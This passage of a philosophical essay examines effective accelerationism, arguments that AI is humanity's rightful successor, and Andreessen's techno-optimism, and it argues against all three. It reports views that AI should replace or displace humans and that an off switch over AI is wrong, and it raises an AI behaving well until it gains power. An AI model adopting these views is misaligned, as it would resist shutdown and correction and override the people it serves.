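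The essay tests the idea with a tree under an invisible dome that lets in only sunlight. The leaves catch some of the light, the tree lives off it, and eventually all of it becomes heat. Without the tree, the light would warm the soil directly and become the same amount of heat. Capturing energy does nothing to preserve the tree, which eventually dies and rots. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much sunlight as the Earth does, even though it has no life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet England's conditions, because they require an outside source of usable energy and, as far as we know, the universe has none, which is a problem for a doctrine about the universe's will.

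Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast a change happens. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamond turns into graphite extremely slowly. Accelerationism is a view about speed, and even if physics did favour a machine civilisation in the end, we couldn't infer from that whether to expect one in ten years or ten million.

If the goal were to maximise dissipation, the best policy would be to throw matter into black holes. The essay calculates that throwing a bacterial colony's food into any realistic black hole left by a star would produce more entropy than letting the colony grow, however long it grew. Verdon can fairly reply that he doesn't want to maximise entropy. In Manifold he proposes measuring progress by how much free energy a civilisation captures and how long it can maintain itself. He ranks civilisations on the Kardashev scale, which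 is based on how much power they use, from a planet's worth to a galaxy's.

This answer avoids the absurd conclusion but gives up much of the argument's basis in physics. The second step of the argument was about turning free energy into entropy. If the goal is now to persist, a theorem that favours dissipation doesn't support it, because something can dissipate a lot of energy and then vanish, as a firework does. Lasting a long time also doesn't require ever more energy or intelligence. Cyanobacteria have lived on sunlight for over two billion years without becoming noticeably more intelligent.

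Verdon also appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and says he is writing papers with people from Friston's school. Friston argues that living things persist by minimising free energy, but he means a statistical quantity, roughly an upper limit on how surprising an organism's sensory input is. Thermodynamic free energy, such as the free energy in petrol, is measured in joules, and organisms gain by capturing it. The two quantities share a name and some mathematics, but an organism such as a tortoise can minimise surprise while using very little power.

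Verdon's best case for growth doesn't need any of this. Conditions change, he says, and a civilisation that stops advancing will have no defence when an asteroid comes. That is a good reason to want telescopes, rockets and engineers. It doesn't tell us whether people should be in charge of them. (NASA managed to shift the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 with people in charge.)

### Variance and top-down control

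The notes apply the same reasoning to institutions. Verdon and Bayeslord think that every hierarchy, from a firm to a state, should keep adapting at all scales, and that nobody should try to control society from the top. They argue that officials work with crude models of what an intervention will do, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can compromise everything below. They would let the free market discover uses for new technologies.

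They also like the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's idea of network states, communities that form online, then acquire territory and govern themselves. They think many such states could try out different laws and compete for members and capital, and they expect this competition to produce several workable models.

Much of this is a sensible case against central planning, but one of the reasons applies more widely. The notes claim that even with total surveillance, control would fail if we restricted ourselves to models that human beings can interpret. People can deliberate only about things they can understand, so this is an objection to a parliament, a company board or a town meeting as well as to a five-year plan. If it is sound, humans can't steer a complex society through the state or in any other way.

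The argument isn't sound as a general rule, because controlling one harm doesn't require a model of the whole economy. The United States removed lead from petrol without one, and the amount of lead in children's blood fell steeply. Leaded petrol came up in Verdon's February 2024 debate with Connor Leahy, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity (Machine Learning Street Talk, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, 2024). In *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer who says he is closer to e/acc on practical questions complained that Verdon took a long time to reach the simple answer that some technologies might deserve a ban.

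By 2026 Verdon had shifted slightly, telling Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks a balance is important. He argues that because only a little information reaches the top, the top should exert only a little control, as when the US Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He could accept some AI regulation of this sort in principle, but thinks that having none would be best for now.

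The mathematical support for leaving markets alone comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" concerns how fast selection raises the average fitness of a population, where fitness means, roughly, the number of surviving offspring. In the simplest case, with types that breed true in an unchanging environment, the rule is

new mean fitness − old mean fitness = variance in fitness / old mean fitness

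Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and half has 1.2. The mean is 1.1, and each half is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The fitter type leaves more offspring and makes up about 54.5 per cent of the next generation, which raises the mean to about 1.109. The gain of about 0.009 is the variance divided by the original mean (0.01 / 1.1), as Fisher's rule states. If both types had the same fitness, the variance would be zero and selection wouldn't change the mean.

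This is why Verdon talks about variance so much. But selection uses up variance unless something keeps supplying more. After twenty generations in the example, the less fit type has shrunk to about 2.5 per cent of the population, and the variance has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Similarly, a market left alone may end up with a single giant firm, and a contest between network states may end up with one kind of state, so someone who wants to preserve variance may sometimes need to restrain the winners.

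The theorem also gives the less fit type no reason to welcome the rise in average fitness. If the type with fitness 1.0 is people and the other is machines, the arithmetic is the same, and the average rises because people make up a smaller share of the population.

Hsu raised a related worry with Verdon on behalf of the people he calls doomers. He suggested that they would welcome as much variance as they could get, as long as someone kept the risk of disaster for humans as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because rare and unpredictable events also produce the great innovations. But people make that trade all the time. For example, building codes that require fire exits help prevent the worst outcomes in theatres without restricting what playwrights write. Some precautions against AI disasters would surely prevent useful inventions too, but we would have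 to examine the precautions to know how many inventions we would lose.

Fisher's theorem also assumes a population in which failures disappear and successes multiply. When a bad restaurant closes, for example, its customers go to other restaurants. We have only one Earth, so we cannot run the test Verdon imagines, which compares an accelerating Earth with a stagnant one as a website might compare two designs.

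### Could unconscious machines win?

A civilisation could rank very high on the Kardashev scale, which measures energy use, and contain no conscious beings. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined such a society, full of economic and technical marvels, and called it "a Disneyland without children". If acceleration leads there, even someone who cares about minds of every kind and has no special loyalty to humans should want to avoid it.

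The notes claim there is "no need to worry" about intelligent "zombies" because such systems would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves just like a conscious one but has no experiences.

But selection acts on what a system does and how much energy it uses. If a conscious machine and an unconscious one do the same work on the same electricity, they are equally fit. If consciousness uses a little extra power and adds nothing to performance, selection favors the unconscious machine. Verdon and Bayeslord would have to show that consciousness makes a machine better at something and that no unconscious mechanism could do the same job with as little energy, but they show neither.

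Effective accelerationists could return to the fourth step of their argument, that consciousness comes with enough intelligence. Highly intelligent zombies would then be impossible, so conscious beings would never have to compete with them. That may be true, but it is a guess about one of the hardest questions in philosophy, and the work of Crooks and England has no bearing on it.

Animals offer better evidence, since consciousness seems to have evolved and survived in at least one lineage, which suggests that it is useful to creatures with brains. But a feature that is useful in one design can be unnecessary in another. Airliners stay up without flapping their wings as birds need to, and chess programs beat every living grandmaster, though hardly anyone thinks the programs enjoy playing.

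A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon by reporting him as saying that a murderous AI wouldn't come about, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. As reported, this is a reason to hope that such an AI won't arise, but it would make that outcome more likely only if the universe really does tend towards more consciousness. The remark does suggest that Verdon thinks consciousness matters.

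What Verdon told Manifold is less clear. He expects machine consciousness to become a serious question soon, and he wants a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. But when rationalists ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he asks them what suffering is, since "from a physics standpoint, it's not even an objective thing". If suffering isn't objective in physics, delight and curiosity presumably aren't either, and his measure would give us no reason to avoid Bostrom's empty civilisation.

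### Why follow the universe?

Even if the physics were correct and the universe did tend toward machine civilisations, the argument would still need a reason for us to help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The notes do the same when they move from a thermodynamic tendency to a policy of following it.

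A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* objects that a physical tendency doesn't tell us what we should do. The comment imagines a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that wouldn't justify refusing to treat her. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that the universe's preference can't be very strong if we can choose whether to follow it, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane has no such choice about gravity.

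Verdon's most substantial reply is his slogan "accelerate or die". He says on Manifold that everything competes to persist, including genes, ideas and companies, and that whatever stands still gets left behind. This avoids Hume's objection by turning the moral claim into practical advice that if you want what you care about to survive, you should make it competitive. Advice of this form can be good, such as telling a parish that wants its church to stand in a hundred years to fix the roof.

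Competing to survive can also change the thing you wanted to save. Verdon acknowledges this problem. He says people who stay exactly as they are slowly become unfit and die out, while people who change quickly lose more and more of what they had in common with their ancestors. He expects some to take each path, including rapid genetic change, merging with machines, and purely synthetic minds with no tie to humans. A person who cares about human beings as they are now has reason to look for a way out of that competition, such as an agreement to limit it, before agreeing to become something else.

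Verdon's second reply is to utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure and minimise pain. He thinks pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether we are likely to survive, so it would be better to pursue survival directly. He is probably right about why pain evolved. But a nurse gives a dying patient morphine because he is suffering, even though his pain no longer signals a danger anyone can prevent and the morphine won't help him survive.

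He also compares critics who find e/acc insufficiently centred on humans to the people who shouted at Galileo. Galileo was right about where the Earth is. The people who want humans to keep running their own affairs make no claim about our position in the cosmos, and no telescope could refute them. (It would also be odd to give up caring about your children because they aren't at the centre of the solar system.)

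Brassier objected to Land that an unstoppable process needs no advocates. The same objection applies to Verdon when he tells Hsu that people can't stop progress and can only avoid needless suffering on the way. Later in the same interview, Verdon says that "the world is way more steerable than you think", which fits his own career better, and describes how he set out to influence American policy.

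In his debate with Leahy, Verdon moved back and forth between modest claims and much bolder ones, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed notes in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*. Mowshowitz reports that at least once Verdon admitted he also valued things other than free energy and growth for their own sake. That is to his credit, but it means he needs something other than thermodynamics to determine what those things are and how much growth to give up for them.

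### Does e/acc now put humans first?

Verdon often talks as if the purpose of accelerationism were to benefit people. On Manifold, he says he wants everybody "to be in control of their own fate" and each person to own a personal AI. He hopes for a symbiosis in which neither humans nor machines are parasites on the other. He thinks AI could lengthen our lives and raise our intelligence, and he considers the biological brain badly underexplored, since it runs on about 20 watts. He also fears that a state or company could get so far ahead in AI that it could dominate everyone else, which he would have no reason to fear if he wanted people to lose power.

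His defenders could add that the cosmic language was partly a performance. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his Beff Jezos account boasting that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In a recorded Twitter conversation (diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023), he described the movement as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity" meant to counter gloom about technology. He now calls Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" and says he took the extreme opposite of the prevailing position because the algorithm rewarded extremes.

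That may excuse many tweets, but not the 2022 notes, because Verdon made the same arguments at length in 2026, speaking as himself. He still derives morality from free energy. According to the notes, people would one day see human-centred views of intelligence as we now see geocentrism, and his line about Galileo makes the same comparison. He has said that his view of centralisation changed, but he announced no such change about the biological substrate.

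Hsu described aliens who judge a civilisation by how much energy it harnesses, pointed out that this was "quite a different goal than ape happiness", and asked Verdon if it was a fair account of what e/accs want. Verdon said, "Yeah, totally," then added that this "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind".

So Verdon's later statements reinterpret the 2022 text without withdrawing it. He allows that humans may be part of the future, and would clearly like them to be, but he doesn't make it a condition. Hsu had earlier asked him about people who want humans to stay at the centre of decision-making, and for whom nothing could make up for humanity's disappearance. Verdon said he understood them, since evolution biases everyone toward their own genes and ideas, but he encouraged them to look at the situation impartially, from the outside. He didn't promise them that humans would keep the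 power to decide, and went on to ask how human culture might be aligned with the persistence of machines. He is "just at peace with all these paths happening", and the futures he expects include one that belongs to purely synthetic minds.

He also says people can refuse to take part, but that others will go ahead and leave them behind. Hsu joked that they could always join the Amish. The Amish run their own communities, but they have little say in the country around them and depend on its tolerance. For example, they can take their children out of school at fourteen because the US Supreme Court allowed it in 1972.

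## The argument that AI is humanity's rightful successor

Verdon won't promise that people will keep the power to decide. A smaller group says openly that people shouldn't keep it, or that it would be good for AI to replace humanity altogether. Their case is moral and depends little on claims about markets or thermodynamics, so it could be right even if Land and Verdon are wrong about both.

### Machines as children

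Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose clay analogy Land borrowed, made this view appealing by describing intelligent robots as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots would match human beings in complexity within a century and then surpass them, and he wrote that we could take pride in such descendants. They would inherit our knowledge and ways of thinking, which he thought mattered more than the genes we pass to ordinary children. He also imagined that living people might join them through surgery in which a robot would replace the patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stayed awake and noticed no difference. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these machines every advantage and bow out when we have nothing left to contribute. He expected taxes on robot-run companies to pay for a comfortable retirement for us.

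Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on machines that learn by trial and reward. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he repeated Moravec's advice about bowing out and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. He also makes a separate four-step argument that AI will take over whether we like it or not. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that he compared AIs with children and asked whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. When an interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

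Parents don't want that button because it would kill their child, but they do want to be able to stop a toddler from running into the road. We also want police to be able to stop an adult armed with a knife. We keep such powers even over people we regard as our full equals. Greater intelligence doesn't give anyone a right to rule either, which is why we don't automatically make the most intelligent person president.

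If AIs are our children, much of what AI companies do would also be wrong, because nobody may copy a child, rent out the copies by the hour, and delete them when a better version is available. We should then probably make far fewer AIs until we know how to treat them well.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept only a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it run the government and decide the future of life. He has proposed two main criteria. The successor must be conscious, and it must be autopoietic, by which he means that it keeps developing new powers and new kinds of value. He calls this expanding range of powers "potentia". An unconscious machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would not qualify, however intelligent it was.

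Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He suggested that we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him saying elsewhere, with an expletive, that opposable thumbs will not be the "eternal locus of all moral value".

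People at the symposium disagreed about what should happen to humans. Some hoped to upload their minds. A biologist wanted to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, but expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for nobody to survive, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they had learned from human writing. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the attendees that AI should remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

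Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Vox concludes that the view is becoming highly influential, but the guest list is only modest evidence for that because it also included Carson.

### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in the journal Bioethics by the philosopher Derek Shiller, spells out the argument that images of torches and children leave vague. Shiller assumes that we will one day be able to build minds with any morally relevant trait we like, including consciousness, love and a sense of humour. He also assumes that we could leave out the traits that make our own lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. We evolved these traits because they helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made life enjoyable.

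Shiller then appeals to a duty most people accept, which is not to wreck the climate for our own convenience. They accept it even though our choice will change who gets born. Different policies lead different couples to meet, so most people alive in 2200 under one policy would never have existed under another, and they couldn't complain that we had made them worse off. Shiller argues that if we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, we should also make it much better when this requires little sacrifice, and he finds no principled line between the two. He adds that almost any large policy does some harm in the far future, so we could hardly permit any of them unless we also counted their benefits.

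Benefits can count in that way without creating a duty to produce them. The good that a new hospital will do may justify the noise of building it, but the town doesn't have to build as many hospitals as it can. Many people also think we have a strong reason not to create a child who would live in agony, but no comparable reason to create a happy one. Shiller has to reject that asymmetry, and he may be right to, but his climate example doesn't refute it.

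His conclusion depends on resources. Suppose an island can support 1,000 humans whose lives each score 60 on some scale of welfare, or 10,000 artificial beings whose lives each score 90. The humans' welfare adds up to 60,000 and the artificial beings' to 900,000. A person who wants the highest total or average welfare would therefore choose the artificial beings. Someone who thinks morality is about treating actual people well, rather than filling the island with whoever would score highest, could still choose the humans.

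Today's machines don't have this efficiency advantage. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 human brains. But supporting a person takes much more energy than running a brain. An average American's way of life uses about 9,000 watts, so Shiller's assumption could come true without an extraordinary advance in technology.

Once such beings are possible, he thinks, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free our resources for them. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not stop anyone from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the last until nobody was left. He calls this the good and decent thing to do but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

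The gentle version, in which humanity dies out through low birth rates, would take a long time. If people everywhere had children at South Korea's recent rate, each generation would be about a third as large as the one before, and eight billion people would become fewer than a thousand after about fifteen generations, or some 450 years. This assumes that everyone goes along with it, and the Amish, whose numbers double roughly every twenty years, probably wouldn't. People who wanted children would make up more and more of each generation, so humanity would probably never die out unless someone used force, which this version rules out.

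Shiller considers three objections. The first is that our imperfections may make our lives richer, because triumph requires obstacles. He replies that we could design creatures with exactly the right imperfections, even gambling problems if those helped, and that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that becoming solvent later will mean more to them. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks building good lives from scratch would be easier than repairing ours, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could differ from each other far more than we do, and that we could always keep a few small communities of humans.

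The last reply is meant as a concession, but it shows what his argument leaves out. Unlike pandas, many people care whether their species will still exist in a thousand years, and they have plans that depend on it, from planting oaks to curing a disease they don't expect to see cured. We would lose little only if artificial heirs could take over these plans. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that they could. He says that part of what gives our lives meaning is a "collective afterlife", the human-like lives that go on after our own deaths, and that artificial beings could help to provide one. A mathematician might be delighted to have such an heir, but a woman who wants grandchildren would probably feel that she had lost something. Danaher gives us a reason to create artificial offspring, but we could do that and still have human children.

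### The plastic forest

Rudolf Laine answers successionists with a parable. You are walking in a forest when a stranger offers you a much "forestier" one, with plastic plants and with drones for birds. You say you like real plants because they grow, smell nice, house insects and rustle in the wind. The stranger says that advanced plastic plants could do all of that, only more so. He adds that your fondness for the old kind is a backward prejudice and that you are depriving future generations of plantier plants.

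Laine thinks that if we list what we like about something and increase everything on the list, we may still lose things we value that the list left out. We can't write a complete list even for a forest, and we would do worse with love or meaning. A successionist might say that we would choose the enhanced version if we tried it. Laine replies that he might also become addicted to fentanyl if someone gave him enough, and that this is no reason to start taking it.

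A commenter under Laine's post objects that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and that Laine should have tried harder to imagine a better one. The commenter describes redwood-sized trees with natural handholds and walkways between them. Some bear peaches and others walnuts, fireflies and glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, the wolves never attack anyone, and there are no ticks. The commenter adds that the forests Laine wants to protect are already damaged. Loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on America's west coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The commenter asks whether Laine would object if someone could bring the giant chestnuts back.

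The commenter is right that the parable doesn't show every replacement to be a loss. But the new forest is better because people would enjoy walking in it more, and nobody asks the trees. When successionists propose to replace humanity, the ones they replace are the walkers. (The commenter would also keep some ordinary forests, for variety.)

Laine has a stronger objection to people who say what ultimately matters is "complexity" or some similar quantity. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million random digits have no pattern, so the program has to contain nearly all of them, whereas a novel of the same length has repetition that allows a shorter program. By this measure, a disk full of static scores higher than the complete works of Tolstoy. Maximizing entropy instead would make the ideal universe a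 thin cloud of gas, and maximizing its opposite, negentropy, would make it one frozen at absolute zero. Laine thinks "intelligence" avoids a similarly silly result only because nobody can define it precisely enough to identify its maximum. He suspects that "potentia" just renames the problem.

One of Faggella's defenders in the comments reads potentia as the growth of many kinds of life that respects people's individuality. On that reading, potentia has no simple maximum, but killing eight billion people would seem to conflict with respecting their individuality. Shiller is less vulnerable here because he values good lives and allows them to be as varied as they need to be. He would be vulnerable only if he reduced welfare to a single thing, such as pleasure, because the best universe might then be uniform matter that feels only bliss.

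Successionists can also argue their case without a formula. The first commenter imagines someone in fifty years who knows an AI called Claude 17 and finds it so kind, wise and poetic that they would rather have it as an heir than a child. If you expect to feel that way one day, the commenter asks, why not agree now? One good reason not to is that expecting evidence is different from having it. The commenter sensibly adds that Claude 17 must not have tricked you or got you addicted to it, but this could be very hard to check if the AI is much cleverer than you.

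### What if the successor feels nothing?

If machines can't have experiences, the island with 10,000 of them contains no welfare. Shiller admits that this worry is reasonable, especially the version in which we may never know whether a machine is conscious. He argues that machines could be conscious because our behaviour comes from neurons, and artificial parts could do what neurons do. If a machine behaved as we do for the same internal reasons, he says, we would be under great pressure to think it had experiences. But today's chatbots may talk about joy because they have learned from billions of pages by people who felt it, and not for the same internal reasons as us.

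Uncertainty about whether the island's machines are conscious does little to protect the humans if we only compare expected welfare. If the probability that the machines are conscious is p, their expected welfare is 900,000 × p, which exceeds the humans' 60,000 whenever p is above about 7 per cent. So someone who maximised expected welfare would replace the islanders even if he were 90 per cent sure that the machines felt nothing. I doubt many successionists would do this.

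They wouldn't have to, because they could keep the humans and study the machines until they knew more.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander lists several things he would want from a successor, including consciousness. He notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. He would be more willing to accept AIs if they were clearly separate individuals. Some models already have millions of copies, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive. He also wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity to survive. A paperclip maximiser would study physics because it helps make paperclips, but it might never make music.

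A candidate successor could fail to meet these conditions and so not count as "worthy". A test of intelligence would be little evidence of worthiness, because a machine could be brilliant at physics and meet none of the other conditions.

### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for opposing Page's view that digital minds should take over. Futurism reports that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The word "speciesism" comes from the animal rights movement, where it means giving less weight to a creature's suffering merely because it belongs to another species. Shiller makes the same charge more politely when he compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race.

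The charge is fair against anyone who says a conscious machine's pain wouldn't matter because it is a machine, but it doesn't follow that we should make way for the machine. A man who believes his neighbours matter as much as his family doesn't have to give them his house, even if they are happier and would enjoy it more. Laine notes that successionism copies the expanding moral circle, the process by which people came to care about women's rights, other races and animals. But those movements extended moral concern to new groups without asking the people already included to give way.

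The philosopher Bernard Williams defended preferring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who wanted to manage human affairs for the best, and thought a person could reasonably answer their arguments by asking which side you were on. Vox argues similarly that nothing has value from a cosmic point of view, only value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". That seems right to me, though a conscious AI would be valuable to itself as well. Successionists then have no cosmic ranking to appeal to, and humans and AIs who each want to go on living would have to share the world or fight over it.

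Laine says that we may defend our slice of the universe without first proving that we deserve it. A commenter objects that if everyone may do that, AI researchers may pursue their own dream, and the AIs may then take everything. But being allowed to defend what you have doesn't allow you to take what other people have.

But partiality has limits. Another commenter asks what we would say if keeping humans in charge made AI systems suffer enormously. Being allowed to feed your own children first doesn't entitle you to whip the neighbours' children to make yours more comfortable. If AIs become conscious one day, people who want to stay in control will owe them decent treatment, and the more AIs there are, the more people might have to give up to provide it.

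*why i am not a successionist* favors a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they do it more slowly and with less total welfare than AIs would. The essay would support building a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but not on the grounds that the successor might be "better".

Another reader of Laine's post thinks arguments like this rely too heavily on the phrase "our actual descendants". This reader feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, expects neither to share more of the reader's present values than the other, and says that neither is "us". When someone asked whether the choice between having a baby and having a robot would then be a coin toss, the reader said that today's robots are generally not better than babies and probably aren't conscious, but that working on robots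 was still a better use of the reader's own time than having children.

I think the reader is right that few of us feel anything in particular for people 400 generations away. But if a successor arrives this century, it will displace people who are at school now, and most of us know some of them. Caring about the far future also doesn't require loving strangers in the year 12,000, because parents care about their children, who will care about theirs, and so on. An AI could join this chain if people chose to raise it and leave things to it, which is roughly what the person with Claude 17 does, but it couldn't join by displacing them.

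Futurism argues that successionism contradicts itself by treating humans as expendable while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important role in the universe. Successionists can reply that consciousness is important wherever it occurs, and that humans only happen to have it first. This reply is consistent, but it gives them no reason to get rid of a conscious species except to save resources. The universe isn't short of resources, since most of the galaxy, unlike Shiller's full island, is empty as far as we know.

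### Musk and the biological bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts up. It loads the operating system and hands control to it. The bootloader usually stays on the disk afterwards, but it no longer controls what the computer does.

Musk's forecast that humanity may be just a bootloader for digital superintelligence hardly changed between 2014 and 2026, but he came to call success an outcome he had once hoped to avoid. In August 2014, he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that this was unfortunately more and more probable. In April 2025, he said it increasingly appeared to be true. Arena's *The Silicon Man* collects these earlier posts. On 5 October 2026, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for such a bootloader.

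Many readers were horrified. Torres quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thought that Musk had finally revealed his true views. Dean Ball understood Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. According to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), Musk seems to mean that humanity will fulfil its purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all" on its way to the stars. The magazine asked xAI, his AI company, whether successionism was company policy and got no immediate answer. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets Musk more mildly, as recasting an old warning while still worrying about safety.

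The magazine added the trampling, but the readers who saw humanity's exit in the post had some precedent. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which people either become the bootloader and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or find a way to merge with machines. Altman wanted to avoid the first outcome. He has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

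Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson on 20 October 2026 that he couldn't see humans staying in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). "So I hope the AI is nice to us," he said, and suggested that it might be a friendly assistant or a gardener. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he said in December that he wanted both humanity and AI to develop.

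He doesn't appear to want humans to die out, and the harshest readings of the October post go beyond the evidence. But he does expect people to lose control once digital intelligence vastly outnumbers ours, and he describes sending that intelligence to the stars as a success. So in his view the outcome can be a success even if people lose control. His reassurance is only about how the AI might treat us, and it could treat us well without leaving us in control.

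Musk also wants to move quickly. Mother Jones reports that Tesla and SpaceX have broken ground on a huge chip factory in Texas, that Musk says its output will be at least $1 trillion, and that the project's website mentions harnessing all the energy in a galaxy.

### Does a worthy successor need to come soon?

If a successor civilisation could last a billion years, delaying it by a century would lose one ten-millionth of that time. A successionist who cared only about the size of that future should therefore accept the delay if it raised the chance of getting a worthy successor by more than one in ten million. In 2003, Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about settling space. On his figures, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

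The best reply for a successionist who wants to rush is that humanity might destroy itself first. Suppose each year carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that rules out any successor. Over a century, the risk is about 9.5 per cent. If rushing gives us a 50 per cent chance of a worthy successor, waiting a century makes sense only if it would raise that chance above about 55 per cent, provided we survive. That may be a small improvement to require, given that nobody can yet say whether any machine is conscious. The case for waiting would be weaker if the yearly risk were higher or if we learned nothing while we waited.

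Faggella wants international governance of the most advanced AI. He fears that companies and countries racing each other would build something powerful but unworthy. On his theory, this would be one of the worst possible outcomes, because it might permanently put out the flame. His views therefore fit poorly with the campaign to build AI as fast as possible, although he is much more willing than most of its supporters to see humans give up power. Sutton is more suspicious of centralised control and has compared calls for such control of AI with calls to control people.

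Shiller sets no deadline. His thesis applies only once we can build beings whose lives are much better than ours, and the comfortable extinction he describes could take centuries.

Anyone who wants a worthy successor has to be able to reject unworthy ones. That means testing candidates for a long time, including to check whether a machine has bad goals and is behaving well only until it has power. It also means keeping the ability to switch off a candidate that fails. Sutton dislikes this off switch, but without it the first sufficiently powerful AI would succeed us whether or not it was worthy.

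## The claim that faster AI gives people more power

Marc Andreessen also wants AI to arrive quickly, but as something people own and use. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he rejects the charge that acceleration takes power away from people, because he thinks they have always gained power through technology.

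### A lever on the world

Andreessen describes technology as "a lever on the world". He says people invented indoor heating because they were cold and vaccines because pandemics were killing them. A good deal of historical evidence supports him. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in twenty-five do.

He also argues that most of the gains from a technology go to the people who use it, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. AI could spread its benefits even more widely than earlier machines, because it can supply expertise, which poor people often have to do without. A company that wants to evict a tenant has a lawyer, while the tenant may have to go to court alone. A good AI could explain her rights and draft her defence overnight. Andreessen calls this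 kind of help "Augmented Intelligence". On his view, a law that slows AI down takes power from the tenant but not from the company, which still has its lawyer.

But Nordhaus's 2 per cent is a share of economic value, and political influence can end up in quite different hands. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026) reports that Andreessen's firm and its two founders have given more than $115 million in the current American election cycle, more than any other disclosed donor. The tenant may win her case and still have very little say in how her country governs AI. (That would still be rule by a few people, not by AI.)

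Andreessen says it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take some choices away from people by deciding things for them, but he thinks abundance more than makes up for this by giving people more freedom to choose how to live. People can have that freedom without political power. Most of Monaco's residents, for example, are foreigners, many of them very rich, who can do almost anything they like with their days but can't vote for its parliament. They can move somewhere else, but if people everywhere had the same arrangement with AI, they would have nowhere to move to.

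Andreessen doesn't think comfort is enough. He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Many people who fear disempowerment have much the same worry about AI.

Andreessen lists Land and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints", along with Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. But he rejects Land's conclusion, writing that people "will always be the masters of technology". He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and that we are all responsible for it. So Andreessen neither endorses disempowerment nor treats it as inevitable. His only support for "always" is past experience with machines that couldn't make their own plans.

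### What a year's delay costs

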